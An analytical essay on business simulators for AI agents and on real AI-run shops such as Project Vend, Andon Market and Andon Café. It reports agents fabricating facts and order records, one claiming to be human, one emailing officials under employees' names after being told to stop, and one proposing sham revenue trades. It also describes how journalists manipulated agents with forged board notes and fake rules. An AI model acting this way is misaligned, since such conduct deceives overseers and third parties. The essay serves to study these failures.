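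In a separate test, Pan and colleagues showed that the public signals match the hidden ranking of product opportunities almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. A program that combined these signals with costs and actual sales finished $63,600 ahead of one that bought the cheapest products. The models had access to the same signals, so either they did not check them regularly or they could not turn them into a plan.

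As in YC-Bench, an agent could understand a problem and still not act on it. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 recognized that shipping and tariffs differed between countries but charged the same price everywhere, and it sold 98 of its 142 orders below cost. GPT-5.5, by contrast, acted when it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock on day 19 of one run. It stopped its own pricing program, discounted the slow products, paused its advertising and wrote a new program with safer prices. Agents in the original Vending-Bench rarely recovered from much smaller problems.

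### When the other firms are agents too

In CoffeeBench, language models also run the tested roaster's suppliers, customers and main rival. These firms bargain through repeated offers and messages, and each tries to maximize its own profit. A plan that works against a fixed formula can fail here because the other firms respond to it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, a small difference given that Sonnet's results varied by several thousand dollars between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with $5,577, and three models did worse than a simple set of rules. The top two models charged higher prices than the others, and Sonnet also paid much less for its beans.

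Sonnet 5.5 also played the other five firms in these runs, so its lead may partly come from negotiating with copies of itself. The choice of counterpart clearly affected the agents' behavior in another experiment, in which Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target. Astra proposed that the two sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that each could report more revenue. Sonnet refused every time, but other models often accepted. A model's score in this kind of market therefore depends partly on which models it deals with.

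### What a simulator can and cannot test

A simulator lets researchers run the second try needed to explain the invented café's wasted bread. In Business Arena, they can save the market and the agent's files and context at any point, then continue from there with another model or another decision. They can also trace each gain or loss to the action that caused it.

The main limitation of these simulations is that they run on written rules. As with the demand formula in Vending-Bench, discovering those rules takes planning and good statistics more than tacit knowledge. In CEO-Bench and Business Arena, programs made entirely of explicit rules beat every model, so whatever the models lacked in those games could be written down. Experienced people may have used tacit judgment to design the programs' rules, but the programs could apply them without it.

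Designers also tend to leave out the parts of a business they can't score. Chen and colleagues reduce the company's product to a single quality figure because they found no reliable way to judge ideas for changing it. YC-Bench gives the exact amount of work in each job and the exact speed of each employee, which few real managers know. A café simulator built this way could test whether an agent orders enough bread, but not whether it notices that a new sandwich tastes bad.

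Realistic counterparts are also hard to simulate. If a language model plays a supplier, an agent may talk it into an absurd price, and Chen and colleagues criticize Vending-Bench for letting suppliers reward unrealistic promises. Fan and colleagues let fixed rules decide every price in their simulation and use a language model only to write the supplier's messages. This makes results easier to reproduce, but charm and goodwill can't bring a supplier below its limit, whereas real suppliers sometimes make exceptions for people they like.

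Most of these studies also have too few runs to measure how often an agent fails badly. An agent that goes bankrupt half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three runs in a three-run test. Business Arena does better with ten runs per model, and random halves of those runs rank the models in nearly the same order. But all ten runs use the same market, as do the three runs per model in CEO-Bench, so they show how much a model's results vary in that market but not how well it would perform in a different one.

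A model can do very well in one simulator and badly in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model in Business Arena, yet it went bankrupt in two of three runs of YC-Bench and two of five runs of E-Commerce Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent, placing first in E-Commerce Bench, second in CEO-Bench's ranking by best run, and near the top in Business Arena and MerchantBench. Some skill seems to carry over between simulators, but a high score in one is weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

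Future scores could become harder to interpret if models are trained on the simulators used to test them. He and colleagues describe their simulation as immune to contamination from training data because the setting is new. That can't last, since they have published the code, as have the makers of several of the other simulators. Future models may learn the rules from the code or practice in the simulator, and Pan and colleagues suggest using records from Business Arena to train agents. Such training might teach a model useful business habits, but it might also teach it the demand formula of one imaginary market.

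Researchers could change the hidden rules and keep the new ones private to test whether an agent has learned to experiment or only memorized the market. In E-Commerce Bench, some products sell worse when their price falls below the usual level. If a new version applied this rule to different products, an agent that had memorized the old market would discount the wrong ones, while one that had learned to experiment would first try a lower price on a small batch.

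## Project Vend: a real office shop run by Claude

Simulated customers can only do what their designers allowed for, while real customers can make unexpected requests. For example, Anthropic's employees asked their office shop for cubes of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop in San Francisco for about a month. *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, dates this first phase of Project Vend from March 13 to April 17, 2025. Backlund and Petersson explain in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that they reused almost all the code from Vending-Bench, replaced the simulated parts with real ones, and had a first version working in about three days.

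### How the shop worked

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told that it owned the business, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

The agent also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and requesting physical help, but the tool couldn't send emails outside the experiment. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. Its employees also came to the office to stock the shelves, and the agent thought it was paying them by the hour.

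Most of the shop's activity came from employees ordering odd items on Slack. Backlund and Petersson had expected Claudius to study its sales, buy more of the popular snacks and try new ones. Petersson had wanted a shopkeeper that would wait until several people asked for the same thing, but the model behaved like an assistant and tended to fetch whatever anyone requested. Project Vend therefore tested pricing special orders and resisting pressure more than it tested planning stock over many weeks.

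Claudius did parts of the job well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost money, starting with a net worth of $1,000 and ending with just under $800, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*.

### The failures of the first month

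| What happened | Most likely cause | Other possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent said it would keep the request in mind. | Poor planning | It never looked up the cost |
| It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. | No tool that showed the cost of its stock | A wish to please excited customers |
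| It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free. | Poor judgment of demand | Reluctance to change any price |
| It abolished discount codes and brought them back within days. | A wish to please | It forgot its decision |
| It told customers to pay into a Venmo account that didn't exist. | It invented a fact instead of checking | The real details had dropped out of its context |
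| It claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blazer. | Loss of coherence | Unknown |

A wish to please doesn't easily explain the Irn-Bru case, because an agent that wanted to please would have ordered the drink. Seeing the profit didn't require a trader's instinct either, since the customer had named a price and a web search would have shown that the drink cost $85 less. Waiting for more requests makes sense for an ordinary suggestion, but not for a firm offer at more than six times the cost. If the agent suspected a joke, it could have asked for the money first.

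The cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius quoted prices for them without research, and Vedomosti points out that the agent had no inventory system for checking what an item had cost. Such a system would have helped, but Claudius could also have written each purchase price in its notes.

The Coke Zero case is close to a test of local knowledge. A customer told the agent about the free drinks, which it couldn't see for itself, and it still didn't change what it was doing, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The agent also hardly adjusted prices to demand. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus went from $2.50 to $2.95.

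An employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked at Anthropic, so a 25% discount for Anthropic employees was a discount for nearly everyone. The agent accepted the argument but later went back to offering the discount. Explaining why would require checking whether its earlier decision was still in its context when it issued the next code. If it was, forgetting can't explain the relapse. Better prompts later reduced the problem, but that doesn't show whether the agent was forgetful or too eager to please. A rule in the prompt would help in either case, because it stays in context and gives the agent a reason to say no.

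Claudius claimed to be a person after a dispute about restocking. On March 31, it described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When an employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and said it had signed its contract in person at the fictional home address of the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times.

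The agent recovered after noticing that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. This false memory helped it return to normal without anyone fixing its context. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. One possible trigger is that the agent noticed real inconsistencies, since its instructions said it was using email when it was actually using Slack. More shopkeeping experience would probably not have prevented the episode.

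Anthropic suspected that the scaffold, the agent's memory and the model's training as a helpful assistant caused the problems, but the first month's results don't show how much each contributed. Tacit knowledge might have helped in several cases. For example, an experienced shopkeeper would probably have sensed that the cube craze was risky. But the agent didn't need tacit knowledge to avoid any of the pricing mistakes, because simple written rules, such as "never quote a price below cost", would have caught the worst of them.

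### The same problems at other machines

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. Andon Labs blamed poor long-term planning, poor general judgment and a habit of putting customers' wishes ahead of profit.

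In the most expensive example, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet held a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1, including $50 store credits. One customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. Another offered $1,000 for 1,000 of the credits. The agent first gave him $1,000 in credit, then agreed to $50,000 when he corrected its arithmetic. It also let him pay the $1,000 bill out of his new credit, which left him almost $49,000 to spend without having paid any money.

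Someone then asked whether the sale was financially viable. The agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,000 against $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and eventually canceled the orders. The agent already had the knowledge it needed but wasn't applying it, since a single question was enough for it to diagnose the problem correctly. Andon Labs, however, takes the episode as evidence of poor reasoning and intuition. It also found that reminding agents of their profit goal and asking them to consider whether a plan was feasible helped keep them on track.

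That pattern suggests that the agents lost coherence when customers pressured them. It also makes it harder to judge what the agents could do alone, because a person asked the useful question.

Some false statements were harder to classify. Agents sometimes gave customers wrong information about their orders, and Andon Labs thinks this usually happened because the facts had left the context window or the agent hadn't used a tool to check them. In another case, which better memory wouldn't have prevented, an agent running GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart. No such program existed, but when Petersson's cofounder questioned the agent, it invented a name and inputs for the program.

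### What changed in phase two

Anthropic upgraded the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, neither of which it had trained to run a shop. Claudius got a customer relationship management system to track customers, suppliers and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for its stock. Claudius could also open websites to check prices and delivery times, set reminders, and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't buy anything without a person's approval.

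Andon Labs also changed how the agent handled conversations. Previously, a single agent switched between perhaps ten Slack threads, each about a different order. In the new version, several branches of the agent worked in parallel, each with context suited to its thread, and shared some memory. Customers still felt they were talking to one shopkeeper.

Anthropic considers enforced procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer requested a new product, the prompts made Claudius research the price and delivery time before giving a quote. Prices and waiting times went up but became more realistic. Anthropic compares these procedures to institutional memory, because a checklist helps new employees avoid their predecessors' mistakes.

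This is a kind of learning on the job, but people did most of it. They noticed that the agent gave careless quotes, worked out what it should do instead, and put the lesson where the agent would see it. The fix also suggests that the missing skill wasn't tacit, because Claudius could get a workable price by following written steps, even if a retailer with 20 years of experience might judge one at a glance.

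The results improved a lot. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Still, in December 2025 Anthropic reported that the business couldn't reliably make a profit, even on its most popular items.

### A manager that said yes

Anthropic and Andon Labs also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. It set targets for Claudius, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Petersson says they prompted Seymour Cash very strongly to put profit first because Claudius kept giving things away.

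Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800.

Fewer discounts might not have helped the shop. Suppose it had given 100 discounts of $2 and eight refunds of $10. Cutting the discounts to 20 would save $160, but tripling the refunds to 24 would cost an extra $160. The real amounts may have been very different. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite its manager.

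Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. According to Backlund, Cash would start out strict, Claudius would explain why one customer deserved an exception, and after some discussion they would agree. Petersson suspects that hours of conversation filled their contexts with each other's messages until both went back to acting like helpful assistants. On some nights, they exchanged grand messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash also made an arithmetic error in one message, giving the gap between $2,649.20 in revenue and its $15,000 target as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

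Adding a third agent, Clothius, worked better. It designed custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius's clearly separate job helped, since it left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, but that became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them, so the profit wasn't due only to the agents' judgment.

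### Practical knowledge: onions and shoplifters

Some of the remaining mistakes look more like gaps in practical knowledge. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions himself, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Cash canceled the deal after another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

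Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know about this law either, but they would sense that a snack shop shouldn't sign unusual financial contracts without advice. The contract would have been a poor one even if it had been legal. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60, and the terms included no fee for taking that risk.

In another case, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand the money, though it had no way to find out who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

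The wage law is public, so the agent could have found it with a search. Its lack of authority was local knowledge that Anthropic could have put in the prompt. Neither a search nor a prompt fully supplies the judgment to stop and check before acting in an unfamiliar area. That judgment may be tacit knowledge, but Claudius could also have failed to check because it was too eager to act. The enforced product research suggests testing this with a general rule to check the law before signing contracts or hiring people. If the rule prevented similar mistakes in new situations, the agent would have needed only a reminder.

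Claudius also accepted claims that most people would find absurd. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one person convinced it that Tim Cook had delivered the votes of every Apple employee, which gave that person's suggestion 164,000 votes. Another employee persuaded it that the vote was about who should run the business, and it declared him the winner. The project's human overseers had to restore order.

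### The Wall Street Journal's machine

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal newsroom try both versions of the shop. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the next three weeks. Reporter Joanna Stern received the deliveries, stocked the machine and recorded its contents. The agent started with $1,000.

The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a few people could talk to it. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes. Then the Slack channel opened to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another journalist cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set all its prices to zero.

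It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. Stern had to approve purchases in this version, so she presumably approved these. A supervisor trying to protect the money would have limited the loss.

After a week, the newsroom switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without approval. At first it refused price cuts and special requests. Long then forged a document about the company's legal purpose and notes from a board meeting that had never happened. According to the notes, the board had suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit.

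Claudius recognized that the notes were probably fraudulent and warned Cash, who demanded confirmation from another board member. But after the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. That is plausible, but the newsroom didn't test it. The agents' first reaction shows that they knew enough to spot the forgery. A full context could have weakened that judgment, or the agents could have talked themselves into being helpful. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same forged notes to two copies of the agents, one with an empty context and one with a context full of irrelevant business messages. If both copies rejected the notes until they started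 discussing them, the discussion would be the more likely cause.

Nobody had tuned the shop to its customers in the newsroom, and the improvements seen at Anthropic's office didn't last there. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team (staff who look for weaknesses by attacking a system), said that earlier models would have done far worse. The comparison between the two versions can't confirm this, because both ended up giving everything away. It's also a poor measure of ordinary shopkeeping, since few shops face dozens of customers who treat bankrupting them as a game.

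### The shop in 2026

The office business continued to improve, and Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it eventually became profitable. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund says that newer models have divided the work sensibly. Cash handles new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests and is better at avoiding quotes that are too low. The agents can also use a web browser to buy from Amazon.

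The agents still fail to coordinate. Once, Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it had placed the order. Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions. Two human employees could make the same mistake, and a purchasing tool that let only one agent handle each order would prevent it.

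Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that a year after the start, Petersson didn't think humans could run the office machine much better than the agents did. But he gave no human results for comparison, and his company builds the system. Profit alone wouldn't prove his claim, because a skilled manager might have made far more from the same customers.

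Another agent from Andon Labs, called Vendo, had mixed results that spring. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked it to buy supplies for a conference while trying to trick it. It rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that claimed official approval for a request, doing better than Cash had with the forged board notes. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. It recorded some items as bought that it hadn't bought, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time.

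Petersson said that the agent was good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred tasks in parallel. More knowledge of conference supplies wouldn't have solved this. The false notes are particularly worrying, since an agent that relies on them may never check whether an order exists. A scaffold could mark an item as bought only after the seller confirms the order.

### How much one office shop can show

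Project Vend's strength is that real people did things its designers hadn't expected. But nobody can tell exactly why the results improved, because Anthropic kept changing the models, prompts, tools and number of agents throughout. Employees also grew tired of asking for discounts, so the number of discounts could have fallen even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

When the project expanded to several locations, Anthropic could have tested the manager agent better by introducing it in stages, as the company in the customer-support study did with its assistant. For example, London could have had a manager agent a month before New York, with the same model and prompts in both places. Comparing a few machines would still have given only a rough estimate of the manager's effect, but it would have been more informative than a single profit curve.

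Playful customers exposed weaknesses that polite customers might not have found for months. But they often tried to fool the agents several times a day at each location, which Andon Labs acknowledges may make the tests less realistic. They also tested the agents' eagerness to please so often that it looks like the main problem in running a business. A shop with ordinary customers might fail less noticeably, by stocking products that few people want.

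Human help also makes the profits harder to interpret. Anthropic says the agents in phase two still needed a great deal of support, both with physical work and with getting out of trouble with customers. People also prevented some losses. In 2025, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to approve the final purchase. A canceled order would hardly affect the shop's recorded profit, but without the approval step the sale could have cost thousands of dollars.

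An invented example shows how much such help can matter. Suppose a shop makes $500 in a month, but staff spend ten hours correcting the agent at $40 an hour and stop one order that would have lost $300. The $500 profit would fall to $100 if the shop paid for their time, or to $200 if they hadn't helped at all.

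## A store and a café with rent, staff and customers

The office shop paid no rent, and nearly all its customers worked for the company whose model ran it. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop for the general public in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. It sells books, candles, art prints, games and snacks, and an agent called Luna manages it. The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, managed by another agent, Mona.

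### Who does what at Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It then gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, and Andon Labs has since switched it to newer models.

Luna did much of the remaining work itself. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock and set the prices and opening hours. According to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that summarized a Bloomberg report, Luna also found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Luna signed the shop up for trash collection, arranged an alarm system and interviewed about 20 applicants. Each interview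 lasted 5 to 15 minutes, with Luna's camera off. Luna hired two full-time workers.

People handled most of the work that carried legal responsibility. Andon Labs obtained the permits and formally employs the workers with guaranteed pay, so people settle the wages when Luna cancels a shift. A separate system compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs staff, who can intervene through Slack.

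### The first weeks

Luna forgot to arrange staff for the shop's opening, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. It also scheduled too few people for the weekend rush, which it corrected after talking to the team, and it ordered too many kinds of scented candles.

These mistakes have different causes. Opening day had no staff because of a scheduling failure, which a tool that rejected any schedule with an uncovered hour would have prevented. Predicting how busy Saturdays get on Union Street takes local knowledge, which Luna could get only after a few Saturdays or from somebody who had worked nearby. Luna couldn't have known which candle scents would sell, but an experienced buyer would probably have started with three or four and reordered the ones that sold.

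Less than two weeks after the store opened, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported Luna's claim that it could turn a profit in three months. The founders thought this unlikely.

By late April, the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says Luna had spent about that much running it. Money spent on stock isn't lost unless the stock fails to sell, and it's unclear from the reports which description is right. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about Luna's management, because a new shop has to pay for paint, furniture and its first stock before it can sell anything.

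### What the shop would have to earn

Luna estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. The report doesn't make clear whether "earn" means sales or what remains after paying for the goods. A rough calculation of rent and wages helps to decide. Andon Market's website lists 56 opening hours a week, and the calculation assumes pay of $22 an hour:

| Cost | Calculation | Per day |
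| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | $7,500 ÷ 30 days | $250 |
| Wages, one person during opening hours | 56 hours × $22 ÷ 7 days | $176 |
| Wages, two full-time workers | 80 hours × $22 ÷ 7 days | $251 |

Rent and wages therefore come to $426 a day with one person in the shop, or $501 with two full-time workers. Neither total includes electricity, payroll taxes or stock. Observer reports Luna's later estimate of monthly operating costs as $14,300, or $477 a day. That estimate can also include little or no spending on stock.

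So $500 makes sense as a target for gross profit, meaning sales minus the cost of the goods sold. If the shop pays $5 for an item it sells for $10, it needs about $1,000 in sales a day to reach that target. Actual revenue was $6,000 to $8,000 a month, or $200 to $267 a day. At best, that is about half the target if $500 means sales, and about a quarter if it means gross profit.

The bank balance fits these estimates. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, citing Time, says it fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, an average of about $7,800 a month. With monthly costs of $14,300 and the reported revenue, the store would lose $6,300 to $8,300 a month. At the average rate so far, the money would run out in spring 2027, with about two years left on the lease. It might last longer, because the first months included one-time costs.

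Luna's decisions don't explain all of the shop's losses. The rent alone roughly equals the shop's revenue, and Andon Labs committed to it before Luna chose any products. Andon Labs also makes customers call Luna to complete a purchase. According to Sources, the call isn't technically necessary, but the company wants people to experience paying an AI. Some customers may enjoy it, but it's an odd obstacle for a shop that needs to at least double its sales.

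### The employee who came late

The clearest record of Luna's management concerns a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. At this worker's rate, the third late arrival would have come around the fourth shift. Luna took weeks to act according to The Star, and months according to most other accounts.

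Andon Labs says the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Stan reports that Luna had been warning the worker and arranging extra training, so it knew about the lateness. It had lost the rule for when to do more, but a manager hardly needs a written rule to see that 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts is a problem. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

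Andon Labs intervened in two steps, which help to separate memory from judgment. It first had Luna search its memory for its own policies, and Luna then recommended a formal warning, according to IBTimes UK. That was the first step in the rule Luna had recovered, and it was defensible, since a fair employer might well give a warning first. Luna recommended "parting ways" only after Andon Labs had more or less suggested it by asking Luna to think more carefully about whether the worker suited the job. People reviewed and carried out the decision.

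Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven models and said that most would have made the same decision as Luna. If the replays included the same prompts, somebody had already raised the question for the models, so the results don't show whether any of them would have raised it without help.

The accounts also differ on which model made the decision. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, but NDTV reproduces a post in which Andon Labs says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8, and the company is in a better position to know.

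A newer model didn't solve the problem. In July, an employee told Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, that they would be half an hour late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe". The employee went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged the incident as "no issue". Average sales are about $25 to $33 per opening hour, so the delay probably cost no more than about $50. The log entry is more worrying, because if Luna records late openings as no issue, its rule about three late arrivals will never take effect, however well it remembers the rule.

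According to News Anyway, this incident came after the dismissal, so Luna had recently been through a long case about lateness and doesn't seem to have learned from it. The friendly reply looks more like the tendency to please that cost the office shop so much money than like forgetting, which is unlikely because everything Luna needed to know had happened that morning.

Luna also did not always get its way when it was firm, and a human manager standing at the counter would have been harder to ignore. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the employee who had been late asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee announced a trip to the store while nobody else was watching the shop.

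### Judging applicants and guessing what neighbors want

Judging people is a standard example of a tacit skill, and Luna has a poor record at it. In its first round of hiring, Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Retail experience is easy to check on a résumé, but it is a weak predictor of whether someone will arrive on time. After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first scheduled interview and who Andon Labs thought might be underqualified and unreliable.

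A missed interview is a warning sign even to someone without a manager's instinct, especially when Luna had just fired somebody for lateness. Luna knew about the missed interview but gave it too little weight, or perhaps rushed to fill the post. The original hiring is harder to assess. If Luna chose the worker it later fired, a better interviewer might have sensed trouble, but human managers also hire people who turn out to be unreliable, and one bad hire can't show that Luna is worse at hiring than they are.

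Luna also set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of the man it hired, according to SUCCESS. There may have been a reason, such as different experience. But a manager who had set wages before would probably have noticed how the gap looked, and anyone could have found it by comparing the pay rates.

At first, a shop needs local knowledge to work out what its neighborhood wants. Luna's shelves included *Superintelligence* and *The Singularity Is Near*, two books about powerful AI, and *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. These suit people who come to see a shop run by an AI, but perhaps not a neighbor who needs a birthday present. The reporter from Sources found the selection "off". iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes few customers and two employees who didn't seem to be doing anything.

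Luna found one sensible way to cope with not knowing local tastes. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written as Luna 13 days after the opening, describes consignment deals with local artists. Under such deals, a shop usually pays the artist only after the work sells, so a wrong guess takes up shelf space but doesn't lose cash. The post also says that people who visit out of curiosity about AI will return only for quality. It reports growing revenue, but 13 days of sales in a new shop that was in the news can't show much.

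As sales accumulate, a lack of local knowledge becomes less likely to explain Luna's ordering mistakes, because Luna has data on which products sell and its employees hear what customers ask for. If it still orders the wrong things after a year, the more likely cause is poor analysis or the lack of a buyer's sense of what to try next.

### Did business boom at the café?

Andon Café opened on April 18, 2026, in the Vasastan district of Stockholm. Its AI agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. Mona's tasks included choosing the coffee beans, setting prices, hiring, accounting and applying for food permits (Business Today, 2026). Two baristas made and served the coffee.

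The claim that business boomed comes from a PYMNTS headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Observer reports first-week sales of 10,000 Swedish kronor, or about $1,068. If the two baristas each worked 40 hours that week, sales came to about $13 per hour of their work, which had to cover rent, coffee and milk as well as wages.

Later figures show a loss. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had sold a little over $5,700 worth of goods since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. The budget had therefore shrunk by more than $16,000, almost three times total sales. If the sales income went back into the same account, Mona had spent nearly four times what it took in. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs, so the café could still become profitable.

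Some of the trade also came from curiosity. Many customers found the idea of an AI manager amusing, one person offered to prepay for 300 coffees to give away, and another AI agent held a video meeting with Mona to learn about running a business. The number of customers who returned in their second month would be better evidence of demand, because it would separate those who liked the coffee from those who were curious about the AI.

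### Eggs, bread and permits

Because food spoils, bad orders lead to losses sooner in a café than in a gift shop. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) repeats these accounts from Andon Labs and describes the baristas' "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's strangest orders. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, which tied up cash but won't spoil.

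Knowing about the stove is local knowledge, which Mona could have got from a short list of equipment. The tomato order is closer to a lapse in practical sense, because Mona chose canned tomatoes to avoid spoilage but overlooked that they make a sandwich soggy. Yet this knowledge isn't tacit, since plenty of people have written about soggy sandwiches. Andon Labs could ask the same model, in a fresh conversation, whether canned tomatoes suit a fresh sandwich. If it said no, Mona had the knowledge and failed to use it when ordering.

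Mona also had a more ordinary problem with ordering bread, much like the one in the invented café. PC Gamer reports that it sometimes ordered far too much and sometimes ordered none, which left the café without sandwiches. A standing order with the bakery would have prevented the days without bread, and setting one up takes no knowledge of the customers. Judging the right amount does take some, but Mona could have adjusted the quantity as it learned. Mona also often messaged the baristas outside their working hours, which a rule in the messaging tool could prevent.

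Mona did well at arranging utilities, advertising jobs and getting permits. These tasks come with forms and instructions, and somebody else usually confirms when they are complete. But it took shortcuts even on these tasks. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human sooner. After being told to stop, it wrote again under another colleague's name. As with the discount codes that kept coming back at the office shop, it may have forgotten the correction or read it too narrowly.

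To get outdoor seating, Mona sent the Swedish police a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, which relays Willison's account. The baristas were on that street every working day, and one photo from them would have shown Mona what it looked like. The agent either didn't recognize that it lacked this information or invented it instead of asking. The sketch also took up the time of officials who had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and the café's accounts don't include that time.

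### Publicity and the missing comparison

Barmann calls Andon Market a shop "with no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs. The suspicion is reasonable, since newspaper coverage of its agents benefits Andon Labs, whose main business is testing models for AI companies before release. A Hacker News commenter doubted that an AI manages the café at all, and suspected that people might be passing its suggestions along. According to Fortune (2026), Petersson describes the café as having zero human "decision-makers". That description would be too strong for at least the San Francisco shop, where people prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal.

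Andon Labs replies that it doesn't want to build a chain of AI-run stores. It expects such businesses to come anyway and would rather run them first, while monitoring every interaction and studying how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have. It says the café is not a commercial venture and exists to expose failures. The company has published many embarrassing ones, which is some evidence that it is sincere, although such stories also attract plenty of attention.

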